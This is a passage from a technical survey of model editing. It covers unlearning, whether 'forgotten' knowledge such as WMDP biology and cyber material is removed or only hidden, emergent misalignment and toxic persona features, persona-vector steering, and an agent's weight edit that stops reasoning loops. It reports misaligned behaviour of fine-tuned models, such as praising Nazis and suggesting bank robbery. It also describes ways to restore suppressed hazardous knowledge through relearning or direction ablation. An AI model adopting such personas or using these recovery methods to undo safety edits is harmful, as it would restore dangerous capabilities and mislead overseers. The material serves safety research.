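leaving out a term for the average activation of all features. For Harry Potter, the neighbouring texts might be about other fantasy novels. The sample sentences, about 20 per subject, come from the same field and are there to keep the model's writing coherent. No person inspects the features. Two of those chosen in Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises, but both turned out to be active on the target subject as well, so a judge who went by the labels would have wrongly dropped them.

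The table shows WMDP biology results as percentages, except for fluency, which a judge model rated from 0 to 2 on texts about the same field. Each cell lists Llama 3.1 8B first, then Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | WMDP biology | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.3, 55.3 | 76.8, 55.3 | 61.2, 46.3 | 1.24, 1.07 |
| ELM | 41.4, 27.8 | 62.2, 40.5 | 55.3, 35.8 | 0.25, 0.14 |
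| RMU | 34.5, 27.8 | 67.8, 48.8 | 59.5, 42.8 | 0.56, 0.76 |
| CRISP | 30.9, 29.7 | 74.1, 54.5 | 60.3, 46.3 | 0.77, 0.92 |

CRISP removed about as much of the targeted knowledge as RMU and preserved more ordinary biology, which is the kind of specificity that features are supposed to provide. It also left the model more fluent, but that is weaker evidence for using features, because CRISP trains on sentences from the field to preserve fluency and RMU does not. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the differences were smaller, and Gemma's score had little room to fall because the unedited model scored only 33.9%.

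Ashuach and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of five scores, only one of which measures forgetting. On the biology task, unedited Llama scores higher overall (56.6) than Llama edited with RMU (52.5), and on the cybersecurity task, unedited Gemma scores higher (52.6) than Gemma edited with CRISP (49.0). The five separate scores are therefore more useful than the overall score.

### The methods on the same eighteen subjects

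The main results of CRISP's original evaluation did not include a relearning test. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) ran one in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, which compared methods on 18 subjects, including Harry Potter, Valentine's Day and World War II. They also introduced EMBER, which edits the embeddings of single tokens. The other methods leave these embeddings unchanged.

EMBER writes each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions plus an error, using a matrix factorisation that lets each direction contribute to only 1% of the tokens. The tokens "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" might share such a direction. EMBER keeps directions that belong mostly to tokens from the subject's texts, has a language model check them, and subtracts them:

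e ← e − δ·Σ yᵢzᵢ

where e is the token's embedding, zᵢ a direction for the subject, yᵢ its amount in that token, and δ the strength. It can run on its own or together with another method. Suslik and colleagues paired it with RMU, with CRISP, and with SNMF, which factorises MLP activations in a similar way and then removes the subject's directions from the MLP weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, Gemma 2 2B first and Llama 3.1 8B second.

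| Method | Subject, multiple choice | Subject, open-ended | Similar subjects, open-ended | Subject after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.3, 84.4 | 52.3, 67.1 | 81.9, 79.3 | – |
| RMU | 43.4, 22.8 | 7.3, 4.2 | 46.0, 44.9 | 56, 70 |
| CRISP | 32.9, 36.9 | 2.1, 4.8 | 41.9, 43.4 | 55, 76 |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9, 22.2 | 12.0, 8.1 | 63.8, 56.4 | 47, 47 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2, 26.9 | 10.1, 10.8 | 69.1, 56.0 | 42, 52 |
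| SNMF + EMBER | 37.7, 29.1 | 9.7, 6.7 | 59.6, 56.1 | 44, 35 |

CRISP resisted relearning no better than RMU, so using features to choose what to suppress evidently does not make fine-tuning remove knowledge more thoroughly. After editing with SNMF and EMBER, which changes the weights directly, both models regained only about 6 points. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind are inherently more resistant, and the PISCES results support this. But EMBER also improved the fine-tuned models, so part of the advantage comes from where the edit is made rather than how.

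The embedding edit's effect seems to come from the specific directions it removes. Random noise of comparable size on the same tokens left multiple-choice accuracy at 62% on Gemma and 77% on Llama, while EMBER alone lowered it to 49% and 46%. EMBER changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any subject. After SNMF and EMBER had removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still described Prince Harry correctly but could not name the main character of the books. The edit did more damage to words more closely tied to the removed subject. With Valentine's Day removed, Llama could describe the scent of a rose but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. The edit covers only English tokens, so a question in another language might get around it.

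Specificity looks much worse in Suslik and colleagues' study than in the PISCES study. RMU and CRISP cut open-ended accuracy on similar subjects almost in half, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that RMU kept 77% to 87% of it. One reason may be that Suslik and colleagues chose each method's settings by multiple-choice scores, which take stronger edits to lower. They left PISCES out of the main comparison because it does poorly on multiple choice.

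Some of the collateral loss comes from the model itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and algorithms fixed and varied only how much a model's representations overlap. With all three unlearning algorithms, models with less overlap lost less of what they were meant to keep, as the geometry of overlapping directions predicts. A better editing method therefore can't prevent all of the damage.

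### Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

Relearning shows that an edited model still had the knowledge, but it doesn't show what kept that knowledge out of the model's answers. Shone and Dunlap, who concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge, looked for the mechanism in models trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before unlearning. Neurons suit this comparison because fine-tuning changes their weights but leaves them in place, whereas an SAE trained on the original model might not fit the edited one.

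新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter. The researchers first changed the test by removing the letters and comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before.

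The neurons showed that the methods lower the score in two ways. In one group of models, text about the subject sets off a disturbance that garbles the later computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input triggers. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test work this way. In two of them, K-FADE and CUT, the activations on cybersecurity questions all shift in the same direction. Ablating that direction raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Farrell and colleagues cite a similar result for RMU, where removing a single direction recovered much of the knowledge.

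In the other group, which includes gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seems to form in the middle layers as before and to disappear only near the output. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text suppress it. Training raised their activations 3- to 50-fold, and several hundredfold in TAR.

In several models, the researchers reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. 新智元 reports that removing a single fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested in their companion study. If unlearning had deleted hundreds of facts, resetting so few neurons should not have brought any of them back. Removing a fact properly also has a recognisable effect. When the researchers disabled the neurons used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*,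 the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez.

Other studies reach similar conclusions without looking at neurons. Deeb and Roger's relearning test restored 88% of the original accuracy, as 新智元 recounts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a Microsoft study that used changed questions and strategic prompts to recover information that had seemed forgotten. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that recovery succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues left adversarial prompts out of their evaluation because they had a negligible effect in early trials, so that test is worth repeating with stronger prompts. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*,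 use small two-layer networks, whose weights researchers can check directly, to study when unlearning removes a concept and when it only suppresses its expression.

Hiding the knowledge may be enough if people can use the model only through a company's interface and prompts can't undo the hiding. It isn't enough for a model with public weights, because anyone can retrain the model.

The same doubt applies to PISCES and CRISP, although 新智元 does not name them. CRISP's objective is to keep certain features quiet on the subject's texts and change nothing elsewhere. A model can meet that objective without losing any facts, and on Llama, relearning brought accuracy back to 76%, not far below the original 84%. PISCES rewrites the vectors that supply the subject's content, which should be harder to undo, and in the relearning tests it was. However, it chooses features by the words they promote and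 drives them below zero, so it mainly keeps Harry Potter's vocabulary out of the model's output. Its poor multiple-choice results suggest that the model can often still recognise the answer.

The evidence that some knowledge was removed is strongest for SNMF with EMBER, because on Llama it scored low in both formats and stayed low after relearning. However, its 35% score is still 10 points above guessing, and the relearning used only a small set of paragraphs about each subject, so more text might have restored more knowledge.

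## Undoing a harmful persona acquired in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as well as its knowledge, sometimes by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Since the code was the same, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write insecure code without being asked.

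The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

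To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer. They gave the model 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature, at a strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten that made it most misaligned.

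The most effective of the ten features is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers labelled it "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When they steered the fine-tuned models away from it, misalignment fell. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

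The researchers chose the ten features on the same 44 prompts they used for the main misalignment score, so the measured steering effects are probably somewhat too large. The rise in the feature's activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones, which is better evidence that the feature matters. But it doesn't represent the whole persona. Strengthening it made the model recommend more illegal acts without increasing its factual errors, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did increase them. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model.

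*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicates the study on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, where the features that grew stronger included ones for villains and gaslighting. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines features for the opposite kind of character, a helpful assistant.

### A character the model already had

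Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that lowers the training loss, and the model takes on those characters' other habits too.

Evidence from neurons gives some support for this. Shone and Dunlap also applied their before-and-after comparison of neurons to models with emergent misalignment, backdoors or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In these models, fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

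Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answer after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected only who was supposedly speaking. For each of four subjects, he summarised these differences as four directions. The four resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. When he added the persona directions to the untouched model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

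An editor can find the directions before the harmful training starts. This doesn't show that the persona came from pretraining, because the model had already gone through instruction tuning.

### Subtracting a persona vector, or adding it during training

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic, are differences in means for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user. A developer can subtract the vector while the model runs. In preventative steering, which is less intuitive, the developer adds the harmful vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

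A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the model can fit the training data best if its reading along the persona vector rises by s. If the developer supplies an amount c, the weights only have to learn

w = s − c

and w is all that remains when the developer stops adding the vector. With c equal to s, training has no reason to move the model along this direction.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared the two uses of steering on a harmless task. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. This also made the model hallucinate more, perhaps because a new fact and an invented one both require it to state something it had no reason to believe. They then increased each kind of steering until the hallucination score returned to its original level, about 20 out of 100.

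| | Accuracy on the new facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector at run time | 37% | Much lower |
| Adding the vector during fine-tuning | 79% | Unchanged |

Subtracting the vector probably made the model reluctant to state anything it was unsure of, including what it had just learned. With preventative steering, the model also lost some of the new facts, but far fewer.

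When the training data are harmless, s is about zero, so by the same formula adding the vector should push the trait below its original level. Chen and Arditi found this on ordinary medical data, where the scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero. Reversing the sign should strengthen the trait, since the weights then have to learn s + c. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once.

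In November 2026, an audit by Tang, Murillo and colleagues, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that preventative steering suppressed traits much less completely. They trained three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the trait scores rose to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait scores at the strongest steering setting, the range of MMLU accuracy across all settings, and how often the models trained on hallucination data complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

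| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | MMLU | Harmful requests, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% | 72.3%, 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% | 61.0%, 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% | 91.2%, 6.3% |

One likely reason for the weaker suppression is that Tang and colleagues added the vector at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer. Fine-tuning could still have instilled the trait by changing the weights in other layers.

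Steering had side effects on safety that MMLU would not have detected. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This was welcome because it counteracted the training data, which had made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. But sycophancy steering raised Llama's compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%, while results on another safety test improved slightly.

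Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors at run time, but from the original models rather than the fine-tuned ones. This brought the traits below 6% and left the text coherent, except with Llama's hallucination vector, where coherence fell to 40%. The original models had much less of the traits to begin with, so the results don't show which method works better.

### Removing or blocking the persona during training

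Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, ablates the unwanted directions throughout training, so training can't lower the loss by using them. Casademunt and colleagues reported that the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the intended task.

Nadaf did something similar with the persona directions in Qwen2.5 14B, and also tried removing them at other points. Each row of the table has its own control because the two training-time experiments trained different sets of weights.

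| Where and when he removed the directions | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without the edit, 27.5% with random directions |
| Weight updates, during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without the edit |
| Activations, after training | 36% fewer | 1.6% more with random directions |

Blocking the weight updates had no effect, which is roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found. The block stops the output matrices from learning to write more along the persona directions, but the model already has neurons that write along them, and training can still make those neurons more active by changing their inputs.

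Removing the directions from the activations reduced the model's score on its intended task, giving bad advice on one subject, from 0.902 to zero. Few developers would want to keep that ability, but the result means that the edit did not separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. Being a reckless adviser on one subject may be part of the persona. The drop in score also exaggerates the loss, because Nadaf scored the narrow task on the same alignment scale, so any general improvement in alignment counts as failing to give bad advice.

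A gentler edit kept the narrow task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose 20 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B in much the same way as OpenAI, requiring each feature to cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a fine-tuned one. They then added a penalty to the training loss. For features that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

λ · average of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the feature's activation in the model being trained, zₖ⁰ its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ the strength of the penalty. Features that misalignment weakens get the same penalty with the sign reversed. Unlike ablation, this leaves a feature alone as long as it stays at or below its original activation.

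After the model was trained on bad financial advice, 40% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the penalized one, because those layers could otherwise learn to work around the penalty. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%, with hardly any additional incoherence.

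The features found with financial advice also worked for other subjects. Penalising them at a single strength reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training. The models became 4.14% worse at the narrow task, and incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Penalising random features did not help, and choosing features only by how much their activation had changed, without testing what they cause, gave at best part of the benefit.

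When training continued for several epochs, or passes through the data, misalignment gradually came back even under a strong penalty, and freezing the later layers did not prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features at the same layer that could now cause misalignment, and penalising these along with the original features kept the rate lower. The model had apparently come to produce the same behaviour through other directions, much as it can recall a fact along several paths.

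### Repairing the model afterwards

BLOCK-EM also prevented more misalignment than preventative steering, steering at run time or two other training methods, at a similar level of performance on the narrow task. However, an editor must first produce a misaligned model to find the features, unless features from another subject work. If the harmful training has already happened, the editor can only repair the model.

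Nadaf's results suggest that targeting the persona directions only partly repairs a model. Removing the directions at run time eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it. Three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning failed. One subtracted the persona component of the weight change, but that component was only 0.3% of the change. Another removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. After this edit, the same small push as before still brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the persona representation extracted from the edited model lay in the directions that the edit was meant to remove.

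Ordinary fine-tuning did much better in the OpenAI study. Wang and colleagues further trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so this repair suppressed the broad misbehaviour more than it undid the original training. Some other bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

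Such fast repairs may be partly an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in the length of the training answers explained most of this. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models. OpenAI's data may not have had this problem, but the result is a reason to check.

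A repaired model can also answer the standard questions well and still give misaligned answers to other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the harmful training data, 0.41% were misaligned. This rate is still very low, so the retraining had removed most of the problem even under this test.

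### Changing the data beforehand

Mixing harmless examples into the harmful data hid much more of the misalignment. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% with the coding prompt. GPT-4.1's rate with that prompt was 31.2%. Harmless training seems to work much better after the harmful training than mixed into it.

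Another approach, inoculation prompting, gives the training examples a system prompt that explains the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 during the insecure-code training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but the model still misbehaved under some innocent system prompts, including one that told it to be honest. Like preventative steering, which uses a vector instead of a prompt, inoculation prompting is meant to make the training data less surprising, so that the model has less to learn about its own character.

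The toxic persona feature may be more useful as a warning than as something to edit. Wang and colleagues found that its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad. The misalignment score stayed at zero until a quarter of the health data or three quarters of the code data was bad. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on 5% insecure code do misbehave when asked for Python strings. The feature may therefore have detected misalignment that the standard questions missed. A developer who sees the feature's activation rise can inspect the data before training further, without steering the model.

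### Larger models

The experiments by Nadaf, by Tang and colleagues and by Ustaomeroglu and Qu all used models with at most 14 billion parameters, but emergent misalignment from insecure code is mainly a problem in large models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 13 models and found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of misalignment. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and almost absent in two of the smallest models. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code produced only 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the same code with an educational purpose produced slightly more, the reverse of the original finding. Bad advice affects small models much more than insecure code does, as the 40% in Llama 3.1 8B shows, so most of the editing experiments used bad advice.

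*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a run-time edit on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training on risky financial advice had raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two versions of steering towards honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, so about half of the misalignment remained. The honesty vector was computed on the model before the harmful training and still worked afterwards. On a separate honesty test, the steered model scored 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the version, compared with 56.3% for the original model.

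## Stopping a small model's reasoning loops: a weight edit that acts as steering

In November 2026, researchers at MIT released a weight edit that acts much like a steering vector but is saved in the model file. It fixes a common fault of small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and sometimes repeat the same few lines until they run out of tokens.

Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck in reasoning loops. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit, and only 7.9% were correct. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score rose to 48.1%.

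Takehi and colleagues present this as evidence that leading models can "natively" read and write weights. Their post also describes experiments in which Astra read the raw numbers of tiny networks without tools. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra repaired Qwen differently. It wrote Python programs to analyse the model and could run it on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt also mentioned looping as a possible problem.

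### A direction for looping

The MIT team released complete logs, from which Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight through Qwen, averaged the residual stream at one layer over each kind of text, and computed

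u = (μ_loop − μ_productive) / ‖μ_loop − μ_productive‖

This is a difference in means, scaled to length 1. Finding it took Astra 15 minutes, and deciding which weights to change and by how much took about eight hours.

### Reversing what the neurons write

Each MLP in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 3,584 neurons. For a neuron with output vector w and activation h, the dot product u·w measures how far it pushes the model towards looping when it is active. Astra replaced w by

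w′ = w − α(u·w)u

Since u has length 1, taking the dot product of both sides with u gives

u·w′ = (1 − α)(u·w)

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along u. Astra chose α = 6, so a neuron that wrote +a along u now writes −5a. If a is 0.1 and the activation is 2, the neuron used to add 0.2 units of u and now subtracts 1 unit. The edit doesn't change what the neuron writes perpendicular to u.

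Astra edited 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19, which comes to 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. It picked the neurons whose output along u was largest on looping text. The choice matters because the formula reverses a neuron's effect, so a neuron that pushed against loops would push towards them after the edit.

Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector u. Let v be the list of those multiples, −α(u·wⱼ) for each edited neuron j and zero for the rest. Then the change to the output matrix W is

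ΔW = u vᵀ

and the MLP's new output is

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + (v·h)u

where h is now the list of all the neurons' activations. At each token, the edit adds the fixed direction u with a strength of v·h. That strength is minus six times what the chosen neurons would have written along u anyway. Wang, Hsu and colleagues therefore call the edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering, and they credit Astra with working like a clever researcher who combines known steering techniques with synthetic data.

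Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, checked the released weights and found that the formula with α = 6 fits them with an error of 0.2–0.3%. The directions in the two layers are similar, with an absolute cosine of 0.85. Syed also found that the chosen neurons write 40–56% more along u on looping text than on reasoning that finishes, which still gets about two thirds of the push that loops get.

### The random direction and other controls

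Barry lists several edits that Astra tried on layers 15 and 19, with their accuracy on practice problems:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| u, every neuron, α = 1 | 33% |
| u, every neuron, α = 2 | 43% |
| u, every neuron, α = 3 | 48% |
| u, 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Removing the loop direction helped a lot, and reversing it helped more. Using a random direction did almost nothing, so the choice of direction seems to matter. However, the formula scales the change by how much each neuron already writes along the direction. If the neurons write less along a random direction than along u, the random edit is also smaller. This may be why Koltcov and colleagues say the MIT experiment lacks a comparison with random edits of the same size, although Astra did test a random direction.

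Syed ran a different control, choosing weights at random and training them by gradient descent on the model's own correct answers to other problems. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4%. Training 1,398 random weights gave 16.3%, while training the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients gave 42.9%. But training 139,750 random weights, slightly more than Astra changed, gave 43.4%. An edit of that size can apparently stop the loops from almost anywhere in the network if its values are well chosen, so the figure of 0.016% makes Astra's edit sound more precise than it is.

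### A linear program in place of the agent

Astra's search had a simple goal: a v that pushes strongly against u on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. The push v·h is linear in v, so Barry could write both requirements as linear inequalities and give them to a standard optimiser:

minimise Σⱼ |vⱼ|

subject to v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

In practice, no v satisfies every constraint, so the program adds a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the program also selects the neurons.

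The linear program's choices can differ from Astra's. For example, suppose two neurons write equally along u per unit of activation. The first has an activation of 2 on both looping and productive text, and the second has 1 on looping text and 0.1 on productive text. Astra's rule ranks the first higher because it writes more along u during loops. With δ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the linear program has to get most of the push from the second, because a large push through the first would disturb productive reasoning just as much.

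Barry kept the eight most useful neurons in each layer and solved the program again for only those neurons. Each solution took about a minute. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
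| Linear program, Barry's direction | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

The program matched Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. Barry used the two layers Astra had chosen, so the comparison covers only part of Astra's search. Koltcov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when their agent edited a model to classify emotions. Its edits raised a score averaged over the seven emotion classes from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. An ordinary regression, written into the weight rows the agent had picked, reached 0.424. In both cases, the agent contributed mainly by deciding where to intervene and in what form.

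For the last row of the table, Barry took the direction from Qwen's own answers, using a repetition detector to label looping tokens. This direction did slightly worse than Astra's on both mathematics tests. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also found that Astra's short synthetic texts give a better direction than Qwen's real answers, but they describe the advantage as substantial. The size of the advantage may depend on how each team labelled the real answers. Synthetic pairs are attractive because the two texts in a pair share a subject and differ mainly in the repetition, whereas real looping answers may come from harder problems.

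The San Diego team also trained v, which they call the sensing vector, while keeping u fixed, and this improved on Astra's edit. Barry then replaced the weight edit with a steering vector and found that it had the same effect. If so, the direction accounts for most of the effect, and it matters less which neurons set the strength.

### An obstacle removed

Maier (2026) stresses in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability, and the MIT team say the same. The team gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

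Syed also tested the unedited model with Qwen's thinking mode switched off, so that it answered without a separate stretch of reasoning, and it scored 41.0% on MATH-500. The original 7.9% therefore mostly reflected how rarely the model finished. The edit's 48.1% is a modest gain over 41.0%, and it takes far more computation, because half of the edited model's answers are longer than about 23,000 tokens.

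Most of the evidence on side effects is reassuring. With thinking off, where there are no loops to stop, the edited model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, which is lower than the original, but the difference could be due to chance. It did slightly better than the original on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test.

It is less certain whether Astra would find such an edit again. Maier notes that the MIT team ran Astra once for each budget of practice runs. With a budget of 25, its edit brought the MATH-500 score only to 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than with a budget of 10.

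Syed's trained edits instead stop the loops by making the model finish early, often before it has reasoned enough. In the next table, which uses the MIT team's settings, an answer counts as correct only if the model finished it.

| Edit | Finished | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
| Astra's with Syed's larger edit at half strength | 91.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

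With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the order of the first two reverses, with Syed's edit scoring 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. The combination's 62.2% is the most surprising result, because Syed's larger edit at half strength scored only 46.7% by itself. Syed chose the strength from three values using MATH-500, the same benchmark used for the score, so the figure is probably a little high, but the combination also reached 59.8% at quarter strength. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the weakened version of Syed's larger edit makes the model stop when it is done. If that is right, "removing an obstacle" includes letting the model benefit from longer thinking as well as making it finish.

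### When a weight edit is the same as steering

For any matrix W that writes to the residual stream and any input h, (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh. Adding ΔW to the weights therefore has the same effect as adding the vector ΔWh to the matrix's output while the model runs. How closely this resembles ordinary steering depends on ΔW.

If ΔW has rank one, the edit closely resembles activation steering, because the added vector always lies along u and only its strength, v·h, changes from token to token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) states the same identity for image generators, where a rank-one LoRA update amounts to a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. ROME's update for a single fact also has this rank-one form.

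A constant steering vector is harder to store in the weights, because v·h would have to be the same at every token. A bias term, a fixed vector that some networks add to a layer's output, would do this exactly. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms in these layers, but Syed found that training had produced a close substitute. In the 1,398-weight edit, 64% of the changed weights multiply four activations in the first three layers, all nearly constant. One has a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067. Adding δ to the column of weights that multiplies it adds about −2.7δ to the output at every token, and that amount typically varies by 2.5%.

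To test this explanation, Syed trained an edit confined to those four columns and then replaced it with fixed vectors. For each layer, the vector is

b = Σ μ_c·Δ_c

where μ_c is the average activation that column c multiplies and Δ_c the change to that column. On 96 problems, the unedited model with these three vectors added scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited weights and 11.5% for the original model. The vectors made slightly fewer answers finish than the edit did, 57 against 69, so the match is not perfect. The test also leaves out the other 36% of the original edit, which may work in some other way.

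When ΔW has rank higher than one, the edit is no longer equivalent to steering with a single vector. A rank-two change adds u₁ in proportion to v₁·h and u₂ in proportion to v₂·h, so the direction of the total can differ at every token. A LoRA update of rank 16 or 32 combines 16 or 32 directions in the same way.

The equivalence with steering also fails for weights that feed into a nonlinear step. Changing a neuron's input weights still moves the residual stream along that neuron's output vector, but the size of the movement is no longer a linear function of any simple quantity. Changing the weights that determine which tokens the model attends to is even less like steering, because the model then brings in information from different tokens, and the resulting change to the stream can point in almost any direction.

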